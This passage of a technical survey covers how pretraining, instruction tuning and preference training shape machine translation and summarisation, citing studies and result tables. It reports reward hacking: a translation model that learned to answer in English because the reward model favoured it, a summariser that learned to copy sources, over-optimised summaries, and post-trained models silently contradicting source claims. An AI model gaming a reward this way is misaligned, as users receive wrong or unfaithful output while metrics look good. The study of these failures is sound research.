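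The models trained without bilingual text could still convey the gist. One of them translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" into correct German but left out "immediately". In another sentence, it translated a man's "kids" as his "family". Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding across languages changed by at most 4%. Text in separate languages therefore seems to be enough for a model to connect their general meaning, while translated pairs teach it which words correspond.

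Developers can also arrange this text deliberately. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with English web documents and machine translations of them. One 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on the documents and translations separately, in random order. Another was trained on 100 billion tokens of documents joined to their translations, then on 20 billion tokens of separate documents. With the same total amount of training, the second model scored 34.03 BLEU on English–French and the first scored 19.25. On English–Swahili, the second scored 13.18 and the first 9.07.

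The order of the two stages mattered. Training on joined documents throughout gave only 14.23 on English–French, and training on separate documents followed by joined ones gave 22.34. The best run also used a new learning-rate schedule for its last 20 billion tokens, while the model trained only on separate documents did not. The new schedule may account for some of the gain, but the run with the reverse order used it too and did much worse. All of these runs still trained the model to predict the next token.

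### Getting a base model to translate

GPT-3 produced the first well-known results for translation by prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that when the prompt only described the task, GPT-3 did worse than existing systems trained without translated pairs. When the prompt included a set of examples, GPT-3 roughly matched those systems on average. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) found GPT-3 especially strong when translating into English.

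In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021), the researchers had each model translate some sentences without examples, then put those translations into the prompt as examples for new sentences.

| Model and direction | No examples (BLEU) | Its own translations as examples (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, English to French | 26.19 | 29.96 |
| GPT-3, French to English | 25.49 | 31.75 |
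| Next-largest model, English to French | 2.84 | 14.32 |
| Next-largest model, French to English | 19.60 | 23.98 |

These examples could not have taught the models any French, because the models had written them. The most likely explanation for the gain is that the examples made it clearer what kind of text should come next, as the Bayesian account of prompting predicts.

The typical mistakes of base models also suggest that they can often handle the languages but fail to start the task or stop when it is done. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Without examples, the model's two main faults were writing past the end of the translation and writing in the wrong language. Both became much less common with more examples. With one example and a good prompt, the model scored 34.2 BLEU from English to French, well below the 43.8 of M2M-100, a model built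 for translation.

PaLM also sometimes wrote in the wrong language. Briakou and colleagues labelled each text in the prompt with the name of its language and a colon. When the names were in English, such as "French:", PaLM wrote in the requested language only 69% of the time when translating out of English. Writing each name in its own language, such as "Français:", raised this to 97%, and adding five examples raised it to 99.9%. The average score on chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, rose from 31.1 to 45.0 and then to 50.3. The researchers had found the native-language labels by looking at the words that came before accidental translations in PaLM's training data. When translating into English, PaLM wrote English 99% of the time even with the English labels.

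Even after instruction tuning, small models can give unfaithful outputs when asked to translate, such as text in the wrong language or a copy of the source. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B gave unfaithful outputs for 19% of sentences from English into Chinese and 42% into Arabic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden states into many separate features, to find features that were consistently active when the model began a translation. Amplifying one of them cut the rates to 10% and 29%. They had identified this feature using only Chinese translations, so its effect on Arabic suggests that it helps start translation in general. In the cases it fixed, the model could already translate the sentence.

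### InstructGPT's loss in French

Preference training can also make translation worse. When OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022, it tested how well each version translated 1,500 sentences from French into English. The table gives BLEU scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | No examples | 15 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 38.92 | 39.93 |
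| After SFT | 36.90 | 35.07 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning on preferences | 24.16 | 26.58 |
| The same, with pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning | 34.28 | 36.76 |

GPT-3's score is much higher here than in the previous table because the test sentences and prompts were different.

Without examples in the prompt, SFT lowered the score by about 2 points, and reinforcement learning on preferences lowered it by almost 13 more. The split is approximate because OpenAI trained the starting models for reinforcement learning somewhat differently. Mixing in pretraining text recovered about 10 of the lost points, but the score was still below GPT-3's.

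Fifteen examples raised the preference-trained model's score by only 2.4 points. The examples should have helped more if the model had merely been unsure what the task was. Some of the fall in BLEU may reflect different wording, and OpenAI didn't publish human ratings of these translations, so the loss in quality may be smaller than the table suggests. InstructGPT's training data was almost entirely in English, so its rewards would have done little to preserve its ability to translate.

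InstructGPT was easier to control in French than GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. OpenAI picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, so it does not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded.

### Training for translation in stages

InstructGPT's developers were training a general assistant, but later projects have used the same stages to improve translation itself. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes systems from Meta that cover more than 1,600 languages, and reports scores for one of them after each of three stages. The table shows scores on BOUQuET, a multilingual test set, measured with xCOMET, a version of COMET on which higher is better.

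| Stage completed | Sentences into English | Sentences from English | Paragraphs into English | Paragraphs from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | .725 | .621 | .527 | .404 |
| SFT | .732 | .611 | .549 | .404 |
| Reinforcement learning | .741 | .616 | .555 | .403 |

SFT and reinforcement learning each improved translation into English slightly. Translation from English didn't improve on this test set, and the score for sentences was slightly lower after both stages than before. However, the accompanying text claims that SFT brought consistent gains on every benchmark and that reinforcement learning made no direction worse. The largest gain was in translation from English, where the score rose from .609 to .656 after SFT. The text attributes this gain to FLoRes+, a standard test set, but the table lists it under Bible translation and shows a smaller rise on FLoRes+,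 from .523 to .539.

The first row does not show what pretraining alone can do. Meta began with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been post-trained. The continued pretraining also included translated pairs formatted as requests to translate a sentence from one language into another, which is very close to SFT. Meta then used SFT to improve translation and to restore any ability to follow instructions that continued pretraining had damaged.

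In the last stage, half of the reward was chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other half was MetricX. This stage did not use people's comparisons directly, but MetricX is trained on human ratings, so it works much like a reward model. Its training data consists of judgements about translation errors rather than what users of an assistant prefer.

Google tested a similar recipe with professional raters. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes applying SFT and then reinforcement learning to released Gemma 3 models. For the SFT data, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 128 translations of each source text, and the researchers kept the best as judged by MetricX. They added human translations for less common languages, and made general instructions 30% of the mixture so that the model wouldn't lose its other skills. The reward for reinforcement learning combined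 MetricX with four other measures, including a model that marks individual errors and another that penalises unnatural wording.

Across 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's average MetricX score fell from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better). This was expected because MetricX was used in choosing the training data and was part of the reward. The COMET score, which was not part of the reward, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators provided better evidence by marking errors in ten language pairs using MQM, where lower scores are also better.

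| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

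The raters found improvements in seven language pairs, no real change in the two pairs into German, and a clear decline from Japanese into English. Mistranslated names caused this decline, while other kinds of error became less common. From English into German, the MetricX score had improved from 1.63 to 1.19 on a different set of texts. Scores on a metric used as a training target can evidently improve even when professional translators see no progress.

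Google gives no scores for the model after SFT alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning. The comparison also doesn't include a prompted base model. It measures how much specialised post-training adds to a released general model, and the gains are useful for Italian, Marathi and Swahili.

### Learning from pairs of translations

Some developers train directly on pairs of better and worse translations of the same sentence, as in DPO. These pairs are difficult for DPO because the two translations are often similar enough to cause likelihood displacement. In 2024, Xu and colleagues introduced *contrastive preference optimisation* (CPO) and used it to make the translation model ALMA-R. CPO drops DPO's comparison with the starting model and adds an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred translation. A later version,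 *adaptive rejection preference optimisation* (ARPO), also weakens the penalty on the rejected translation when the two are similar.

Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026), in *CLewR*, give the ARPO loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_w + \log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \tau\,\ell_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected translation of a source text. The first term is the SFT term. In CPO, $\tau$ is always 1. In ARPO, $\tau = \min(e^{\eta z}-1,\,1)$, where $z$ is the difference between the two translations' average log probabilities per token and $\eta$ is a setting. With $\eta = 1$, a difference of 0.1 gives a $\tau$ of about 0.11, so training hardly pushes the rejected translation down. At a difference of 0.7 or more, the full penalty applies.

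Dragomir and colleagues compared these methods with DPOP, a variant of DPO meant to keep the preferred output's probability from falling. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from English into Romance languages.

| Model | Before | DPOP | CPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.85 | 23.26 | 33.53 | 35.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.10 | 24.43 | 27.68 | 30.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 | 31.53 | 1.47 | 33.50 |
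| GemmaX2-9B, already trained for translation | 37.27 | 38.23 | 36.36 | 38.50 |

Preference training greatly raised the scores of the first three models, except for Llama with CPO. Llama's initial score of 1.70 is too low to be a fair measure of its Spanish or Italian. More likely, Llama doesn't reliably produce a translation when asked without examples, a fault that a few examples greatly reduced in BLOOM. GemmaX2, which already translated when asked, gained little more than a point at most. Its scores cover three languages rather than six, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rows.

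The experiment doesn't show that the models needed information about which translation was worse. CPO and ARPO include an SFT term, and the published comparison has no version trained on the preferred translations alone. Such a version might have produced much of the improvement. Ordering the training pairs from easy to hard in each pass through the data also raised Gemma 2's score with CPO from 33.53 to 36.24.

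### When the reward is wrong

A translation model trained by reinforcement learning can find outputs that score well but are bad translations. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, measured a severe case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of translations of the same sentence. Each translation receives a relative score of

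$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes translations with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If a reward model gives every translation in the group full marks, all of them equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that sentence.

One of the reward models generated written reasoning about each translation separately, then scored the translation. Another ranked the whole group of translations together. The researchers had trained both only on Chinese–English examples, then used them to train a translation model on ten languages. They evaluated the results with BLEURT, a learned metric similar to COMET, and with a language model that gave scores out of 100.

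| Reward | BLEURT: Chinese to English | BLEURT: English to seven languages | Judge: Chinese to English | Judge: English to seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 67.07 | 57.14 | 85.50 | 65.71 |
| Translations scored separately | 68.63 | 27.53 | 89.01 | 8.15 |
| Translations ranked as a group | 67.41 | 64.65 | 89.85 | 83.86 |

With separate scoring, the model learned to answer in English when asked for German, Spanish or other languages. The reward model evidently gave high scores to good English even when another language was requested. Both measures rose for Chinese to English, where English is correct, so a developer who tested only that direction would have thought the training had worked. Training with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model also caused a drift towards English, but the average damage was much smaller.

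Comparing translations with each other made the reward more reliable. On difficult Chinese and English texts containing idioms, slang and specialised terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked an expert's translation above a weaker model's 51% of the time when it scored the two separately and 89% of the time when it was given both together. A weakness of group ranking is that the best of several bad translations still receives a positive score.

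A language check is a simpler way to discourage translations into the wrong language. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a translation no reward unless a language-identification program recognised the target language. Translations that passed received the average of two learned metrics, XCOMET and COMETKiwi, as their reward. The models had already had SFT for translation in 46 languages, so the results separate the effect of the reward-based training from that of SFT.

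The check doesn't prevent subtler drift. Reinforcement learning raised XCOMET but lowered spBLEU, a form of BLEU based on word fragments, by an average of nearly 5 points. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after reinforcement learning recovered about three-quarters of the lost spBLEU and kept most of the gain in XCOMET. Compared with SFT alone, the averaged models scored 1.17 points higher on XCOMET with a reference translation and 1.21 points lower on spBLEU.

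Han and colleagues give less weight to the remaining loss because spBLEU measures only word overlap. This criticism is fair, but XCOMET was part of the reward, so it isn't an independent measure. The same problem applies to their finding that their largest model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the two metrics it was trained to maximise. TranslateGemma's results for German show why human evaluation would be needed to settle the matter.

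### Choosing the audience and tone

An accurate translation can still be wrong for its purpose. For example, French has two words for "you", and the formal one would sound strange between close friends. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested whether models could adjust a translation to its audience and tone. In one test, a 27-billion-parameter model translated "I am glad that you agree" using the formal "vous" in a rather stiff sentence. When instructed that this was a sarcastic message between two female friends, the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement."

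A language model judge scored *adaptedness*, the fit between a translation and its purpose, from 0 to 100. The judge always received the instruction, even when the translating model did not. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's average score for translations from English into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese.

| Prompt | Adaptedness |
|---|---|
| Three fixed examples | 74.2 |
| Three fixed examples, with the surrounding paragraph | 71.8 |
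| Five examples similar in meaning to the sentence | 77.1 |
| Three fixed examples, with an instruction about audience and tone | 85.4 |

Before rounding, the instruction added 11.1 points and the similar examples added 2.9. This is the clearest evidence in translation that instructions can control something that ordinary examples do not. But the two prompts contained different information. The instruction described the purpose of the sentence, while a program chose the examples by topic and meaning, without regard to tone. Five sarcastic messages between friends might have worked much better than five sentences about agreement. Merx and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one way of choosing examples.

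Including the surrounding paragraph made the translations slightly worse, even though it often implies who is speaking to whom. This supports the view that the form of the information matters. When Gemma 3 27B first used the paragraph to write its own instruction and then translated the sentence, it achieved 71% of the gain from instructions that a person had checked. Most of the benefit of an instruction came from describing the situation rather than from direct orders such as "use an informal tone".

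Instructions helped most in conversation (16.5 points) and least in how-to articles (2.5 points). But when Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was given instructions, the share of its Javanese outputs that were in the wrong language or weren't translations at all rose from 7.0% to 45.5%. Among the outputs that were translations, adaptedness still improved by 14.7 points. Training a small add-on to imitate the 27-billion-parameter model largely fixed the failures, cutting them to 4.0% of outputs.

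Automatic scores were again misleading. XCOMET fell in all five languages when the prompt included an instruction, while the judge's scores for meaning and adaptedness generally rose in the larger models. The judge's adaptedness scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a native speaker's in French, but only 0.54 in Khmer and 0.57 in Ukrainian.

The Gemma 3 models were all instruction-tuned, and the study did not compare them with their base versions, so it cannot show how much of this control comes from post-training, let alone from preference training. A base model could get the same information from the layout of a document, such as a chat log between two friends in which each message is followed by its French translation. These studies did not test whether that would work as well as an instruction.

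### Where pretraining alone is adequate

For widely used languages, a large base model given a few examples can convey the meaning and stay in the right language. With five examples, PaLM averaged 40.6 BLEU into English from its four best-represented languages, 40.0 from a middle group and 35.4 from the least represented. Translations of this quality are adequate for reading a foreign text or producing a first draft. A system trained for translation may do better, as M2M-100 did when compared with BLOOM.

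Writing in a less common language is harder than understanding it. When PaLM translated from English, its chrF score was 62.9 for the best-represented languages and 47.4 for the least represented, although it almost always wrote in the requested language. A prompt can specify Khmer as the output language, but it can supply only a little of the Khmer that the model did not learn.

Alastruey and colleagues tested how far a much longer prompt could make up for this. For each sentence, a program searched a large collection of translations and added up to 80 relevant pairs to the prompt. In 31 language directions with many stored pairs, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average chrF++ score on sentences from 24.3 to 28.2. Meta's translation model, made from a Llama model of the same size, scored 39.8 without any retrieved pairs. Since SFT and reinforcement learning had changed its xCOMET scores only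 slightly, most of its advantage probably came from continued pretraining on text in those languages. A model that doesn't know a language well enough benefits more from additional text in that language than from additional judgements about its translations.

Adequacy also depends on how much error the user can tolerate. Given five examples, PaLM wrote in the wrong language about once in 1,000 sentences. A person who reads every translation can ask again, but that rate may be too high for a company that publishes translations without checking them. A language check like the one Han and colleagues used in training could catch most of these errors without changing the model. It would not catch a wrong name or an insulting tone, so for unattended use a developer would need human evaluation of those errors, however the model was trained.

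## Summarisation

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a sentence or two giving the gist. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) prompted the model to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" to the end. They had the model write 100 more tokens and kept the first three sentences as the summary.

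The summaries were poor. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave the same prompt to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles averaged 20.6 across three forms of ROUGE, while a program that copied the first three sentences of each article scored 31.6. The researchers also read 30 of GPT-2's summaries and found that 24 made claims that were not in the article.

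### Why raters rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues then applied preference training to the base model without SFT first, so their experiment separates the two stages unusually well. Raters picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times, and the researchers used these judgements to train GPT-2 by RLHF. For comparison, they trained one model with SFT on the summaries that came with the articles, and another with SFT followed by preference training.

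The table gives the results for news articles. The last column shows how often people preferred the model with preference training alone over the system in that row.

| System | Average ROUGE | Accurate summaries, out of 30 | Preference-only model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 20.6 | 6 | 91% |
| SFT | 31.1 | 19 | 80% |
| SFT, then preference training | 31.6 | 20 | 74% |
| Preference training only | 28.7 | 29 | – |
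| First three sentences of the article | 31.6 | not given | 40% |
| Human reference summary | – | not given | 84% |

On Reddit posts, people preferred the preference-only model to the base model prompted without examples 96% of the time. But the last two rows of the table suggest a problem, because the trained model beat summaries written by people and lost to a program that only copies. The model had also learned to copy, taking 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries whole from the source.

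Raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not told how to treat copying, which helps explain this. A sentence copied from an article is usually still true, whereas these models often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together when they paraphrased. The base model sometimes copied, and raters tended to choose those summaries because they were accurate, so preference training made copying more common.

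Raters also preferred a text's first three sentences to the human summary for 89% of news articles and 97% of Reddit posts, which accuracy alone doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters worked quickly by checking mainly whether a summary was copied. The researchers collected judgements continuously while the model was training, which made such habits hard to catch. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, raters agreed with the researchers 46% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and chance agreement would be 25%.

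The model had therefore learned to do what the judgements rewarded. The training gave the developers good control over accuracy but almost none over whether the model condensed the text in its own words.

### Better judgements on Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to improve their labellers' judgements. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

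They filtered a collection of Reddit posts down to 123,169 whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limited the influence of length on the judgements. They first trained GPT-3-style models with SFT on these summaries. Then they collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning on models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

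Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries to the post authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after the researchers controlled for length. Preference training had made the summaries longer, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over SFT alone.

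Labellers also scored the summaries out of seven. They gave full marks to 45% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model, 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size and 23% of those written by the original posters. The gain was greatest in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary includes. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before cycling to the beach on his first date. The SFT model's summary included the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. The preference-trained model's summary was the same length or slightly longer, and also included that it was his first date, that they would be cycling and that he was nervous.

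The improvement carried over to news articles, which neither of these models had been trained to summarise. The preference-trained model clearly beat both the SFT model trained on Reddit and models with pretraining alone. It came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. This is good evidence that the gains from preference training can transfer to a related kind of text, though it doesn't show how far they extend beyond summarisation.

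The reward model had learned some of what matters in a summary. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, while other people preferred that version 84% of the time. But for edits that improved a summary by shortening it, the figures were only 63% for the reward model and 76% for people. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries despite the researchers' care.

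### Optimising the reward too far

To measure how far a language model would exploit such errors, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the models moved further from the SFT model, the reward model predicted more improvement, but people's preference for the summaries fell. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

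The formula for the optimum of preference training suggests how this can happen. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward model gives ordinary summaries a score of 1 but wrongly gives 4 to a kind of nonsense that the starting model writes once in 100,000 outputs. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the nonsense by $e^3$, or about 20, so it appears about once in 5,000 outputs. With a weaker penalty, at $\beta = 0.25$, the same mistake multiplies the odds by $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, and 62% of the outputs are nonsense.

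ROUGE was a worse target to optimise for than a reward model. In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues sampled several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, either from ROUGE or from a reward model. Choosing from more samples improved quality at first and then reduced it. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

They also tested whether the probability an SFT model gives a summary measures its quality. Between two summaries from preference-trained models, people chose the more probable one no more than half the time. The reward models agreed with people 62% of the time. Larger SFT models were not reliably better at predicting people's choices, which suggests that the human comparisons contained information that more accurate imitation of Reddit summaries would not supply.

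### Preference data compared with better examples

Stiennon and colleagues' main comparison gave preference training one important advantage. The SFT models learned from whatever Reddit users had written about their own posts, while the preference data came from carefully trained labellers. A fairer test would have trained the SFT models on good summaries written by the same labellers. The researchers acknowledge this and say they couldn't afford to run that test. Collecting the preference data had already taken thousands of hours of labelling, and reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

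*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that test. InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, and people commented on how to improve each summary. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on these 100 revised summaries.

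The table combines their results with those of Stiennon and colleagues. The two studies used different evaluators and test posts, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Preferred to the post author's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | 19% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | General instruction tuning | 35% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | SFT on 100 of InstructGPT's first attempts | 44% |
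| GPT-3, 175 billion | SFT on 100 revised summaries | 51% |
| GPT-3-style, about 13 billion | SFT on Reddit users' summaries | 43% |
| GPT-3-style, 1.3 billion | The same, then preference training | 61% |
| GPT-3-style, 6.7 billion | The same, then preference training | About 70% |

GPT-3 was given only an instruction and the post, so its 19% win rate measures prompting without examples. Fine-tuning on a hundred well-chosen examples raised it to the level of the posters' own summaries, which agrees with the LIMA result that the choice of SFT examples can matter more than their number. However, the examples came from InstructGPT, which had learned from human judgements, so they passed on some of that training. With only 100 test posts, the fine-tuned models' win rates also have standard errors of 5 percentage points. The much smaller preference-trained models still have the highest win rates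 in the table, and no experiment here shows that SFT could match them.

### Five examples and a base model

News summaries give a more favourable picture of prompting. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate ten large models and two systems fine-tuned for the task. The workers judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that the article supported it, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles:

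| System | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (base), no examples | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3 175B (base), five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Cohere 52B (base), five examples | 99% | 3.42 | 4.48 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 350M, no examples | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 175B, no examples | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned on news summaries | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 |
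| Reference summaries | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |

Without examples in the prompt, instruction tuning mattered far more than size. The smallest instruction-tuned model scored higher on all three measures than a base model with 500 times as many parameters. The large base model often did not follow the instruction. For an article about an expensive handbag, it wrote a readable summary with one factual error, then added "What is the main idea of the article?", a question like those on school worksheets.

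Giving GPT-3 five examples removed most of the difference between it and its instruction-tuned version. GPT-3 then did as well as that version on faithfulness, and about as well overall as BRIO, a system trained specifically for summarisation. The instruction-tuned version was still slightly better on coherence and relevance. A large base model given a few examples is therefore adequate for many purposes when summarising short news articles.

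The examples have to be good, though, because models pick up their faults as well as their format. Zhang and colleagues also tested XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose reference summaries are sentences from the opening paragraph. The dataset removes those sentences from the article, so the reference can contain facts missing from the rest of the article. Raters found only 37% of these references faithful. Putting five of them in the prompt raised the coherence of GPT-3's summaries from 2.78 to 4.69 but lowered the share that were faithful from 80% to 69%. For the large instruction-tuned model, faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%.

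Zhang and colleagues can't tell which part of instruction tuning caused the gains, because OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models. They suggest three possible causes: better summaries in the SFT data, learning from human preferences, and training on many different tasks.

### How the measure changes the verdict

Poor references also distort the scores, because a system can do well on ROUGE by making the same mistakes as the reference. On XSum, systems' rankings by ROUGE and by faithfulness had a correlation of −0.27, so systems with better ROUGE scores tended to be less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues instead used new summaries by paid freelance writers as references, the correlation became clearly positive.

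The choice of measure can determine whether preference training appears to work. In Ziegler and colleagues' news experiment, the SFT model scored higher on ROUGE than the preference-only model, but people preferred the preference-only model 80% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between SFT summaries, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, between the better summaries from preference-trained models.

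Human preference has its own faults, as the copying model showed. A judgement of which summary is better also mixes accuracy, coverage and style in unknown proportions. Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between summaries of about equal length by the freelancers and by the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3, and neither was preferred overall. Individual raters had consistent but opposing preferences, and agreement between them was close to chance. One rater, who had also written summaries for the study in an original style, chose the model's summaries 57% of the time, although they copied more from the source text.

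By 2026, some researchers had concluded from results like these that large models had solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 with human summaries. The sources were harder than short news stories and included very long texts, scientific papers, groups of documents, multimodal material and European legal texts in 24 languages.

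People ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher out of 5 for informativeness and faithfulness, but rated the summaries by GPT and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. The models followed the order of the source more closely than people did and compressed it less. When the researchers commissioned new human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

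Liu and colleagues think earlier studies missed this advantage because a single overall judgement favours fluent text. That can't fully explain it, since people also preferred the human summaries in overall rankings. Longer, more specialised sources and better human references probably account for much of the difference. All five models were finished assistants, so their weakness in informativeness and faithfulness can't be attributed to preference training in particular. Newer models have appeared since the study, but it shows that a capable model's polished summary can still omit or distort important content.

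### When the model has learned to reject the source's claims

A summariser should report what a document claims, even when the claim is false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether post-training interferes with this. They built 940 pairs of short documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the two documents in a pair differ only in that claim, which agrees with what models have generally learned in one version and contradicts it in the other.

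Some pairs concern health misinformation, false science or social bias, which the researchers group as safety-related. Others concern plain facts and mathematics. A control group covers questions without a settled answer, including political ones. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if the model adds a clearly separate disclaimer. Softening the claim, correcting it within the summary, reporting its opposite and refusing to summarise all count as unfaithful. Another language model sorted the outputs into these categories.

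The researchers followed Olmo-3-7B through post-training. The table shows what percentage of the model's summaries were faithful for documents whose claims contradict what it has learned.

| Stage completed | Safety-related | Facts and mathematics | No settled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.8 | 88.7 | 99.3 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 83.1 | 95.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (final model) | 81.3 | 82.7 | 97.1 |

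The model was almost always faithful when it had learned to accept the claim. The difference in faithfulness between the two versions was 5.0 percentage points after SFT and 11.3 after DPO. Larger models changed more. With Tülu 3 70B, DPO cut the share of faithful summaries of contradicting safety-related documents from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share that silently reported the opposite of the source rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. This is a serious failure because a reader who sees only the summary cannot notice it.

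This test did not include base models. To extend the comparison back to pretraining, Zahraei and colleagues sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final Olmo model and sorted them into faithful and unfaithful ones. They then scored the same summaries with the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of the model:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt containing the document, $y$ is the summary and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Subtracting $\log P(y)$ corrects for phrases that are probable in any text, so the score reflects how much the document raises the summary's probability. The researchers counted how often a faithful summary scored higher than an unfaithful summary of the same document.

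Every version of the model favoured the faithful summaries more than half the time. For safety-related documents, this preference dropped sharply at DPO and recovered only partly, leaving it weaker in the final model than in the base model. For the other two groups of documents, DPO made little difference, and the preference was stronger in the final model than in the base model.

The two tests don't fully agree. In the summaries the model actually wrote, DPO also reduced faithfulness on facts and mathematics by 5.6 points. The scoring method uses only summaries from the final model, so it measures how each version ranks another model's text and can't show what the base model would have written.

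### Causes of the drop at DPO

Zahraei and colleagues suspected that the safety data contributed to the problem, so they ran the Tülu 3 post-training recipe on Llama 3.1 8B with and without it. Removing the data made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related documents, which is good evidence that the data contributes. But the overall difference in faithfulness between agreeing and contradicting documents fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because the model became slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Removing the data also lowered the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4.

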